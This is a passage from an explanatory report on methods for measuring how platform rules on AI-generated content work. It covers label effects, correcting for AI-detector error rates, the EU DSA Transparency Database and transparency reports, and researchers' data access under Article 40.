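Suppose that a label cuts a post's views by 12%, as in the invented example of platform A. If A labels only 14% of its AI-generated posts, as Instagram did in March 2026, the average AI-generated post loses

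0.14 × 12% ≈ 1.7%

At LinkedIn's 67% it loses 8%, although the label and viewers' reaction to it are the same in both cases. An 8% fall would show up in most datasets, but a 1.7% fall is easy to miss among ordinary weekly swings in views.

To recover the effect on a labelled post, researchers divide the overall effect by the change in enforcement:

effect on a labelled post = overall effect ÷ change in the share of posts labelled

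The change in the labelled share also has to be a difference-in-differences, because the comparison platform, B, may label some posts and A may have labelled some before the rule. Suppose the labelled share rises from 5% to 47% on A and from 5% to 12% on B. The difference-in-differences is 42 − 7 = 35 percentage points. If AI-generated posts on A lost 4.2% of their views relative to those on B, the effect on a labelled post is a loss of 4.2% ÷ 0.35 = 12% of its views.

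Dividing the overall effect by the enforcement rate is valid only if the rule affects views solely through the labels, leaving views of unlabelled posts unchanged. This condition often fails because viewers who avoid labelled posts will watch other things, including AI-generated posts that the platform missed. If each unlabelled post on a platform with 14% enforcement gains 1% in views, the overall effect shrinks from −1.7% to −0.8%, and the division gives −6% instead of −12%. The condition also fails if creators stop posting when they hear about the rule, because the rule then changes which posts exist.

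Dividing by a small labeling rate also magnifies any error in that rate. Fifteen labels out of 105 is consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 22%. An overall drop of 1.7% in views could then mean that a label reduces a post's views by between 8% and 19%, before allowing for any error in the 1.7% itself.

Even when the division works, the result applies only to posts the platform managed to label. Those are mostly posts whose creators used well-known tools and left the marks in, and viewers might react differently to a label on a skilful fake. The undivided 1.7% is the right figure for what Meta's rule did to Instagram in March 2026, as Meta actually applied it.

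### Measuring prevalence with an AI detector

If a ban is effective, the share of AI-generated posts should fall relative to a platform without one. Researchers can estimate that share by running AI-detection software on posts from before and after the ban began. This method works better for text than for video. Stanusch and colleagues coded videos by hand because they found no tool reliable enough for the blurry, mixed footage that people post.

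Detectors make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of human-made posts that the detector flags, and the true positive rate is the share of AI-generated posts that it flags. The observed share of flagged posts mixes the two:

observed share = true positive rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

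Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). If a detector flags 2% of human-written posts, 80% of AI-generated posts and 4% of all posts, the true AI-generated share is (4 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or about 2.6%. Out of 10,000 posts, roughly 256 are AI-generated, and the detector catches 205 of them. It also flags 195 human-written posts, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

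Now suppose a ban halves the true share to 1.3%. The observed share falls only to 3%, because the detector still wrongly flags 2% of human-made posts. Someone reading the raw figures would think the ban had removed a quarter of the AI-generated posts.

If the false positive rate stays the same, it cancels out of the before-and-after difference, so dividing the observed drop of one percentage point by 0.78 gives the true drop of 1.3 points. False positives would still distort a percentage change.

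### Where the error rates come from

Detector makers usually publish error rates measured on a set of test texts, and the rates on real posts may be much higher. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open detector so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human test texts. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost no AI-generated text was online. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The wrong flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates.

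Old posts from the platform under study are therefore the best source for the false positive rate. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) does this for scientific papers, taking the rate from papers written between 2020 and 2022. It also assumes that the detector misses no AI text, which lowers the estimate of how much there is. In the example above, that assumption would lower the estimate from 2.6% to 2.0%.

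The sample of old posts has to be large to give a reliable false positive rate. In a survey of pregnant women, 5.3% tested positive for HIV, which Edwards and colleagues correct to 2.4%. But the false positive rate came from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive, and the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure itself. The corrected figure can also be negative. If the detector flags 1% of posts and the researcher assumes a 2% false positive rate, the formula gives −1.3%, which means that the 2% is probably wrong for those posts.

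The true positive rate is harder to measure, because doing so requires AI-generated text like the text people post. When Visokay and colleagues discarded test texts that overlapped with their main detector's training data, its true positive rate on English text fell from 90% to 73%. The rate also depends on how hard people try to hide their use of AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on passages that language models had written in imitation of a particular author. The detectors missed about 13% of them, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand, which posters could also use to avoid detection.

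A ban gives people a reason to disguise their AI-generated posts. Suppose that a ban removes nothing, so the true share stays at 2.6%, but users now edit their AI-generated posts well enough to cut the detector's true positive rate from 80% to 40%. The observed share falls from 4% to 3%, just as it did when the ban removed half of the AI-generated posts. We therefore can't use the detector's output to distinguish an effective ban from one that taught people to disguise their posts.

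### Comparing platforms with different error rates

The share of posts a detector flags can also mislead when researchers compare platforms. GPTZero, a company that sells an AI detector, runs it on the posts that users of its browser extension scroll past. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports that between July and October the detector flagged 42% of posts on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. LinkedIn may well have the most AI-generated text, but detectors are weakest on short text, as Visokay and colleagues point out, and posts on X tend to be short. The sample also reflects what the extension's users follow.

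A difference-in-differences study removes a constant gap between platforms, but not a difference in how well the detector works on each. Suppose the true share of AI-generated posts doubles from 10% to 20% on both platforms A and B, and A's new rule has no effect. The detector wrongly flags 2% of human posts on each platform, but it catches 80% of AI-generated posts on A and only 50% on B, where posts are shorter.

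| | Observed before | Observed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A (80% caught) | 9.8% | 17.6% | +7.8 |
| Platform B (50% caught) | 6.8% | 11.6% | +4.8 |
| A minus B | 3.0 | 6.0 | **+3.0** |

The study would report that A's rule raised the share of AI-generated posts by three percentage points, even though both platforms had followed the same trend. Dividing each platform's change by its gap between the two rates, 0.78 for A and 0.48 for B, gives an increase of ten percentage points on each, so the estimated effect is zero.

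Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group separately if the error rates differ. A comparison of two platforms over two periods would then require four corrections, each using error rates measured on similar posts.

A second detector is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Visokay and colleagues left a commercial detector out of their estimate because it tended to miss the same AI-generated texts as the open one from the same developer. Epoch AI also warns that companies can update a detector without notice. If that happens during a study, the change in error rates will look like an effect of the rule, so researchers should store the posts and run one version over all of them at the end.

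## Using transparency reports

Outsiders can use test posts and AI detectors to estimate how much AI-generated content a platform catches. Platforms also publish counts of what they remove, demote and label, which cover far more posts than any outside sample. EU law has made much of this reporting compulsory since 2023. But the counts include only posts a platform acted on, and companies fill in the same official form in very different ways, so the most obvious comparisons tend to be misleading.

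### What platforms publish

Platforms publish some figures voluntarily, such as TikTok's total of more than 4 million AI-generated videos labelled in a year. The company chooses the period and what to count, it can stop publishing the figure at any time, and outsiders can't recalculate it.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires two further kinds of report. When a platform removes or otherwise restricts a post, it must send the user a statement of reasons explaining the decision and file a copy, without personal data, in the DSA Transparency Database. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened the database on 25 September 2023 and received 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months of 2026. Many statements have nothing to do with social media. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found that Google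 Shopping alone filed about two-thirds of the statements in the first 100 days.

Platforms must also publish transparency reports, which give totals instead of individual decisions. Platforms with more than 45 million EU users must do so at least every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports include the number of items taken down and complaints received, and the error rates of automated moderation. Formats and categories varied widely between companies until a regulation in force since 1 July 2025 introduced a common machine-readable template. The largest platforms published their first harmonised reports in February 2026 and their second in August. The new categories match those of the database, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents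 this as a way to check each source against the other.

### What one record holds and omits

The fields in the European Commission's *API and Schema* cover most of the ways platforms treat AI-generated content. A platform can record that it removed, demoted or labelled a post, or that it cut off payments. It must also give the type of content, and the options include "synthetic media", image, video and text. Other required fields cover the kind of violation, the dates of the post and the decision, the countries where the restriction applies, and whether software detected the post or made the decision. In principle, a researcher could use these records to count the AI-generated posts Instagram demoted on a given day, which a test-post audit cannot do.

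The database does not contain the moderated posts, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, so nobody outside the company can use it to check whether a post filed as synthetic media was made with AI, or how many people saw it. Researchers who need the posts have to request them under a separate part of the DSA. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that the format also has no field for how the user can contest a decision. It has no field for the result of an appeal either, so a count of removals may include posts that the platform later restored.

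The reason for a decision is also hard to recover. None of the 16 violation categories covers undisclosed use of AI, so a platform that acts against an unlabelled video will probably choose "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", the most common category in the database. The optional keywords for deepfakes cover only child abuse material and deepfakes shared without the consent of the person shown. Platforms can also record content as synthetic media, but Sekwenz (2026) notes in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that such a record does not establish that the platform acted because the content was synthetic. For example, a platform that removes a deepfake of a celebrity promoting an investment scam may file the video as synthetic media, even though it would have removed it under its fraud rules anyway.

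The database's form may lead companies to use catch-all categories, which researchers have often blamed on the companies, because its categories do not fully match platforms' own rules. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the categories with platforms' terms and conditions and found that the two partly concern different subjects. The evidence is only suggestive, since part of it comes from a classifier that agreed modestly with a single human annotator.

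Changes to the database also limit what researchers can compare over time. On 1 July 2025 the Commission dropped the category for pornography, added categories for cyber violence and introduced the keyword for deepfake child abuse material. A series that runs across that date can jump or fall to zero without any change in moderation. The Commission keeps the daily files online for only 18 months before moving them to internal storage. By December 2026 researchers can no longer download files from before June 2025, so a new study of the automatic labels TikTok introduced in May 2024 would depend on saved copies.

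### Why a count of removals is not a measure of success

The number of posts a platform removes depends on how many break its rules and on how many of those it catches. If we ignore posts removed by mistake,

removals = posts × share that break the rule × share of those caught

Suppose users publish 1 million posts in a month, 2% of which break a rule, and the platform catches half of those. A year later, 4% break the rule and the platform catches only a quarter of them.

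| | Posts that break the rule | Share caught | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A year later | 40,000 | 25% | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Removal counts in transparency reports can hide a rise in rule-breaking. If 20,000 posts break a platform's rule one year and 40,000 the next, and the platform removes 10,000 each year, the reported count stays the same while three times as many rule-breaking posts stay up. The count can also make a successful rule look like weaker enforcement. If a new rule persuades half of the original offenders to stop, so that only 10,000 posts break it, and the platform removes 5,000 of them, the platform appears to have halved its effort.

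A comparison group does not solve this problem. If another platform also removed 10,000 posts in both months, difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero, because it cannot separate the number of posts that broke the rule from the share caught. Researchers need an independent estimate of that share. If a reliable audit found that the platform caught 25% in the later month, they could divide 10,000 by 0.25 to estimate that 40,000 posts broke the rule.

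### Eight platforms, 630 million records

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the most thorough check of these sources since the new format began. It compares all 630 million statements that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' first harmonised reports.

The content-type field, which matters most for AI-generated content, was nearly useless for comparing platforms. X marked almost all of its 218,000 statements as synthetic media, while TikTok never used the option. Taken at face value, these entries would mean that X moderated almost nothing but AI-generated content and that TikTok left it alone, even though TikTok reports labelling millions of AI-generated videos. X's figures are implausible in other ways. In the database's first 100 days, X gave synthetic media as the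 type for 99.8% of its statements, and the most common keyword on them was adult sexual material. It also claimed to have handled nearly all of them manually, on the day the user posted.

Sekwenz counted 153 million synthetic media statements across all platforms up to 28 April 2026, of which Facebook filed 118 million, Instagram 31 million and X 2.7 million. These numbers reflect which platforms use the synthetic media field. A spike in late April came mainly from Facebook, but the database can't show whether Facebook had started removing more AI-generated posts or filing more of its removals as synthetic media.

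About 130 million of the statements recorded removals and 19 million recorded demotions, but only 1.4 million recorded labels. That is less than TikTok says it labelled in a single year. One likely explanation is that platforms must file a statement when they restrict a post, and a label that leaves the post's reach unchanged may not count as a restriction. Labels that creators add are not platform decisions. Sekwenz therefore warns against using the low figure to judge how often platforms label AI-generated content.

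Trujillo and colleagues then compared the totals. The table covers actions that platforms took, without an outside complaint, against posts that broke their terms. The last column gives recall, the share of rule-breaking content that a company says its automated systems catch.

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the company's report (millions) | Self-reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|
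| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 73% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 93% |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 94% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 95% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 87% |
| X | none | 20.87 | 99% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | 99.96% |

YouTube's own report gives nearly 180 times as many actions on user content as the database, 29.95 million against 0.17 million, although the two should agree. Almost all of YouTube's statements in the database concern advertisements, so a study that used them to track its treatment of AI-generated videos would mostly measure advertising policy. X files statements only for illegal content, so the database has no entries for breaches of X's terms. That probably rules out using the database to study X's loss-of-pay rule for undisclosed AI-generated war videos,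 since such a video breaks X's policy but not necessarily any law.

Dividing a company's correct removals by its recall, the share of all violations it caught, appears to give the total number of violations. At Facebook's rates, a company that removed 100 posts, 96 of them correctly, and caught 52% of all violations would have faced 96 ÷ 0.52, or about 185 rule-breaking posts. The same calculation for YouTube's 30 million actions on user content gives about 17 billion rule-breaking items in six months, but YouTube's recall figure is unsuitable for this calculation because YouTube probably worked it out differently from the other companies.

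Even the plausible figures combine every kind of violation and cover only automated systems, so they don't measure how well a platform enforces its AI rules. X reported recall of 99%, but it labelled fewer than half of Rijsbosch and colleagues' test files. Accuracy, which companies also have to report, is even less informative. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule and the system misses half of those but makes no other errors, it still classifies 99.95% of posts correctly. Facebook reported accuracy of 100% but recall of 52%.

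### Late and missing records

The DSA requires platforms to file statements "without undue delay". In the second half of 2025, the median gap between a decision and its statement was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok. LinkedIn and Snapchat filed on the same day, and YouTube usually filed a day later. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days and then spread the backlog over the remaining months.

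These delays can shift the apparent date of a rule change. If TikTok began removing a certain kind of video on 1 September, about half of that day's removals would still be missing from the database on 18 September. A chart of X's statements by filing date would show a surge caused only by a backlog. Researchers can correct for this by sorting statements by decision date, which each record includes, and leaving out the latest weeks until the late filings have arrived.

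Some dates are wrong. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in data from 2024, TikTok filed on a single day more than 12,000 statements that dated the decision before the post. They made up only about 0.1% of that day's statements, but a researcher who selects posts with unusually short delays could end up with a sample full of them.

The automation fields would help date a change such as YouTube's move to automatic labels in May 2026, but they are unreliable too. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet they have not marked a single statement in the database as fully automated.

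### Looking for a change around an election

Tessa and colleagues used the database to look for a change in moderation around a known date, much as a study of AI rules would. EU countries held European Parliament elections on 6–9 June 2024, and several platforms had told regulators that they were taking special measures. The researchers collected the 1.58 billion statements that eight platforms filed for March to October 2024. They tracked each platform's daily number of decisions and the average time between a post and the decision about it.

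They divided the period into three phases, separated by the election and by the European Parliament's vote for the Commission's president on 18 July, and measured the trend in each. They also used software to search for dates when the level of a series shifted, and examined what kinds of content made up the largest spikes.

Most platforms' counts rose somewhat faster in the weeks after the election, but nothing tied the changes to election content. The spikes had other causes, such as a wave of fraudulent advertisements on YouTube and fake job offers on LinkedIn. The software found shifts that clustered on dates such as 29 June and 19 July, which the researchers linked to new EU sanctions on Belarus and a worldwide computer outage. Those links are weak evidence, because a news search for almost any date would turn up some event.

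LinkedIn was the exception. In September it removed or restricted a batch of comments for election misinformation, about 45 days after users posted them. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) could identify the batch in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, an earlier version of the study, because LinkedIn chose the specific category for harm to elections instead of a catch-all.

Tessa and colleagues offer two explanations for finding so little. Platforms may not have changed their moderation, or they may have changed it in ways the database does not capture, such as limiting the spread of posts before anyone had to remove them. Under the removals formula, the daily count could also have stayed level if election misinformation increased while platforms caught a smaller share of it. The study also had no comparison group, since all eight platforms faced the same election on the same days.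 Its result therefore cannot show that moderation stayed the same, and a similar null result after a new AI rule would not show that the rule had no effect.

### Uses that survive

Comparing one platform with itself over time avoids the differences in how companies fill in the form. In the second half of 2025, Pinterest filed about two statements per monthly EU user and X about three per thousand users, a gap far too large to reflect moderation alone. If Instagram records demotions in the same way in November and December 2026, a jump after 2 December could show that Meta had begun limiting unlabelled AI-generated posts. Demotions of other content on Instagram could serve as the comparison group. A jump would not show whether creators had begun to label more posts.

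Daily records are essential for measuring a rule's effect. The next harmonised reports will cover July to December 2026, and Meta's rule applied for only 30 of those 184 days. If the rule doubled the number of demotions per day, the half-year total would rise by only about 16%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary growth.

Researchers can compare EU countries in fewer cases than the database's format suggests. Each statement lists the countries where a restriction applies, but *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) found that platforms applied 99% of decisions uniformly across the EU and its close partners. In the 439 million statements it studied from late 2023 and early 2024, only TikTok, YouTube and X reported any country-specific moderation. Norway and Iceland appear in the database and do not vote in European elections, so they might have served as a comparison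 group for the 2024 election, but uniform decisions leave almost no difference to measure. A national law that led TikTok to block certain AI-generated videos in one country would be a better case.

The harmonised reports may add a little here, because TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave the error rates of their automated moderation by country, although the Commission had asked for them by language. Researchers could compare TikTok's figures for Poland and Spain with the gap in labelling that AI Forensics found between the two countries. The comparison would be rough, since TikTok's rates cover all its rules. The database lists countries only in its full daily files, not in the lighter version.

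Comparing the database with the reports is most useful for catching false alarms. Suppose a platform's demotions in the database rise from 1 million to 3 million between two half-years, while its reports show 2.9 million and then 3.1 million. Most of the increase probably comes from more complete filing, and a study that attributed it to a new AI rule would be wrong. Close agreement, as on Facebook and Pinterest, is weaker evidence than it looks, because both totals come from the same company and neither includes posts the company missed.

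## Getting data from platforms

The DSA database and the transparency reports cover decisions but don't contain the posts. Researchers need post-level data, meaning a record of each post's date, author, views and label, to learn whether a label reduces a video's views or whether a ban drives creators away. Platforms supply some of this through their own tools, and EU law entitles researchers to ask for more. Researchers also copy pages themselves or collect records from users. All of these sources leave some posts out, and a change in what they leave out can be mistaken for an effect of a rule.

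### Access that ended in 2023 and 2024

Much research on social media relied on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program request thousands of posts at a time. Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and the next year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing mismatch since then between the demand for independent evidence and the data available to produce it. Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce's report on the problem. The report concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026).

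These losses came at a bad time for research on AI rules. Meta introduced its "Made with AI" label in May 2024 and closed CrowdTangle that August, so a study that relied on the tool would have had about three months of data under the label. X announced its penalty for undisclosed AI-generated war videos three years after it ended free access.

### Public posts

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts. Approved researchers analyse most of the material inside a controlled online environment instead of downloading it, so any AI detector they use on it must run there. TikTok has a Research API for approved researchers, and X sells access to its API.

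Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe X's API as heavily monetised and TikTok's as incomplete and buggy. Faults in TikTok's API prevented them from collecting public posts with certain hashtags and from certain accounts. A researcher who doesn't know about such faults may mistake an incomplete set of posts for a complete one.

Article 40(12) of the DSA requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them, to give researchers access to publicly visible data, in real time where technically possible. Researchers apply to the platform itself, and those at non-profit organisations qualify as well as those at universities. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request no more than they need, according to *Art. 40 DSA*, a copy of the text from the law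 firm Hannes Snellman.

The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, points out that the researchers can live anywhere.

Platforms have been slow to comply. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists the Commission's actions up to October 2025. In July 2024 the Commission provisionally found that X was failing to give researchers its public data. It accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress in June 2025 and reached provisional findings against Meta and TikTok in October. In December 2025 it fined X in its first final decision under the DSA.

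In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). That deadline falls in mid-January 2027, two and a half years after the provisional finding. In the meantime X announced its war-video penalty and began adding AI labels automatically, so researchers had to study those changes without the data access that the DSA requires. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million, but over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods, not data.

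On 31 August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, ChatGPT and the games platform Roblox to the list of designated services. Newly designated services have four months to comply, so Reddit's duty to share data begins around the end of 2026. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a breach as 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Reddit is the most useful addition for studies of AI rules, because its communities write their own. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT was designated as a search engine and that the duty covers its search function. ChatGPT's data will therefore reveal little about what people post elsewhere.

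### Internal data under Article 40(4)

Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, lists examples of data researchers may request, several of which would fill gaps left by outside methods. Changelogs of a platform's moderation systems could show the day it switched on automatic labels without announcing it. Archives of moderated posts and accounts could supply content the platform took down. Researchers may also request the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users. If a platform tested its AI label on randomly chosen viewers, outsiders could obtain a randomised comparison that they cannot run themselves.

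Applicants for non-public data must meet the conditions for public data, belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. Their research must help people understand a systemic risk or assess what a platform does to reduce it. A study of TikTok's AI labels would probably qualify, since TikTok reports on them in the yearly risk assessment the DSA requires. A study of whether illustrators left an art site after an AI ban would be harder to justify, and most sites with outright bans are too small for Article 40 to apply.

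Researchers apply through an EU portal that opened on 28 October 2025. They can apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country decides, and the one in the researcher's country gives only an initial opinion. The deciding regulator is often Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated when the portal opened. It accepts documents only in English or Irish, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

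The regulator has 80 working days to refuse or to send the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the deadline and the conditions of access. It may extend that time if it gives reasons. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds either that it does not have the data or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request.

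The regulator rules on the objection within another 15 days. Commercial interests do not justify an automatic refusal, but they can lead to stricter conditions, such as analysis on a secure server from which researchers cannot copy the data. If the platform still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation. The regulator can decline. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and up to 40 more to reach a settlement, and if they fail the regulator's decision stands. An application that went through every stage without an extension would take

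80 + 5 + 20 + 40 = 145 working days, plus 15 + 15 days

or nearly eight months.

The claim that data do not exist may be the hardest to answer. In its comments on the draft rules, Meta insisted that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building tools to log events (Annabell, 2026, *Regulating a floating signifier*). If a platform never stored which viewers saw a label, no request can recover that information.

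It is safer to ask platforms whether a post had a label. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). To produce those figures, TikTok must record both the label and how it was added. The total is far above the 4 million in TikTok's voluntary count, which probably covered an earlier period or a narrower kind of label.

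Platforms must publish catalogues of data that researchers can request. Annabell found that Meta and Google mainly linked to datasets and APIs they already offered, while TikTok listed mostly numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando listed the widest range of data, including A/B tests and documents about moderation. The catalogues need not be complete, and researchers may request data that isn't listed, such as A/B tests.

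### Few applications and no approvals

In the Irish regulator's 2025 survey, 103 researchers planned a total of 602 requests in the first year (Mason Hayes & Curran, *The DSA two year on and what’s next*). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). That is about 8% of the number planned for the full year.

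Nobody had obtained data by then, a Commission official told Brandstätter (2026) for *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, reports that still no request had been approved on 16 September. Regulators may have approved one since, but the studies of AI rules published so far had to rely on other sources.

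Goanta and Iamnitchi were part of a team that applied on the portal's first day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused it on 19 February 2026, finding that the application failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because some documents were in a language the regulator does not accept. It had also given too little justification for the data and the period it requested.

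Researchers studying a rule change should find that last requirement easier to meet, because their method requires data from a fixed period before and after a date. For the other requirements, they need help from their university's lawyers and data protection staff. Goanta and Iamnitchi now regard Article 40 as a legal procedure rather than a kind of grant application. They also warn that people outside the team may not be allowed to see the data, which would make published results hard to check.

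### Copying pages and asking users

Researchers who cannot get data from a platform often scrape it, using software to open pages and save what they show. Scraping needs no approval from the platform and records AI labels as a viewer would see them, including whether they sit in a menu. But platforms often forbid scraping in their terms and may block the accounts involved. Scraping also captures only what the platform shows the scraper. The 30 top search results that AI Forensics collected for each hashtag are a sample of what TikTok and Instagram promote, which is a poor guide to everything people post there.

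An open data dump is a file of posts that a site publishes for anyone to download. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, publishes such files, which is a large part of why so much research on AI bans concerns its sites. Researchers can all work from the same file, so they can repeat each other's studies exactly.

Users can also donate data. People in the EU have a right to a copy of the data a platform holds about them, and they can pass it on to researchers. Others install a browser extension, similar to GPTZero's, that records the posts they scroll past. Donated data can show what people saw, and an extension can save a post before the platform removes it. But volunteers may differ from other users. If heavy users of AI tools are more willing to take part, the sample will contain too many AI-generated posts. Weller advises combining these sources with DSA access, according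 to Bruns's notes.

### What missing posts do to an estimate

Most of these sources contain only posts that were still online when the researcher collected them. Suppose users of platform A post 1,000 AI-generated images in the month before a ban and 1,000 in the month after. By the time a researcher collects both months, 5% of the earlier images have disappeared, compared with 30% of the later ones, because A has been enforcing its ban. Platform B has no ban and loses 5% of the images from each month.

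| | Posted before | Found before | Posted after | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A (ban) | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Platform B (no ban) | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 | 950 |

Difference-in-differences gives a drop of 250 images, or 26%. That is a fair estimate of how much less AI-generated content remained on A, but it is wrong as an estimate of how creators responded, because nobody stopped posting. Andres and Slivko faced this problem with NetzDG because they could not see the tweets that Twitter had deleted. An archive of moderated posts would include the 250 images that A removed under its ban. Adding them back brings the later month's count to 950 and the estimated effect on posting to zero.

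Removal can also distort average views. If nine AI-generated videos have 500 views each and a tenth has 10,500, the average is 1,500. Popular videos attract more complaints, so the platform may remove the tenth. The average then falls by two-thirds to 500, even though the other nine have lost no views.

Posts also disappear for ordinary reasons, such as a user closing an account. If 2% of posts vanish each month and a researcher collects a year's worth on one day, about 21% of the oldest posts will have gone, and almost none of the newest. Posting will seem to have grown by about 27% over the year even if it was flat. A comparison platform corrects this only if its posts vanish at the same rate. It is safer to collect every post at the same age, for instance a week after publication, and check later which have gone.

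API terms can require researchers to refresh their stored data and delete any posts that are no longer on the platform, which are the posts a study of removal needs. Researchers approved under Article 40(4) have some protection, because platforms may not impose such requirements unless the regulator's request includes them.

API data may also omit the label, in which case researchers have to open each page to look for it or use hashtags such as #AI as a substitute. Hashtags find creators who are open about using AI, so they give a poor sample for testing whether a disclosure rule changes behaviour. Records that include the label may not include the date it was added, which can hide much of its effect. For example, if a video would get 1,000 views without a label, 800 of them in the first two days, a label that is added on the third day and cuts views by 12% removes only 24 views. A comparison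 of total views would then show a loss of 2.4%.

Samples from two platforms also tend to differ, perhaps because one comes from search results and the other from an API. A stable difference cancels out in difference-in-differences, but a rule can change which posts get into the sample. Since 2 December Instagram has limited the reach of realistic AI-generated posts without labels. If those posts also drop down the search results, a researcher who samples from search will find a larger share of labelled posts and may wrongly conclude that creators are disclosing more.

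### What a two-platform study has to collect

Researchers need the same records from both platforms, collected in the same way and on the same days.

| Record | Use | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from several months before the rule and after it | Checking whether the platforms moved together beforehand | API or scraping |
| Removed posts and the date of removal | Separating removal from creators' own restraint | Repeated collection or Article 40(4) |
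| The image, video or text itself | Testing for AI with the same method on both platforms | API, scraping or a data dump |
| The label, who added it and when | Measuring enforcement | Scraping or Article 40(4) |
| Views at a fixed age, split by whether a recommendation led to them | Detecting demotion | Article 40(4) for the split |
| A permanent identifier for each account | Finding out who stopped posting | API or Article 40(4) |

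Researchers have to test for AI separately rather than rely on a platform's labels, because the number of posts labelled as AI-generated jumps when labelling begins, even if creators have changed nothing.

Researchers should start collecting data when the platform announces the rule, or earlier, because it is hard to find out later how many views a post had at a given age, or to recover posts that have since disappeared. A researcher who applied for internal data on 2 December, when Meta's rule began, might wait until about the end of March 2027 just for the regulator's decision. Public data saved in the meantime would at least cover the first weeks.

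Access can also end partway through a study, as it did for users of Twitter's free API. Losing the comparison platform is as damaging as losing the platform whose rule is being studied, because the method subtracts the change on one from the change on the other. Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a separate application for each platform, so one refusal can make the comparison impossible. A comparison group within the same platform, such as the unpaid X users who are not subject to the war-video penalty, needs only one application.

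## Estimating the effect: the Stack Exchange bans

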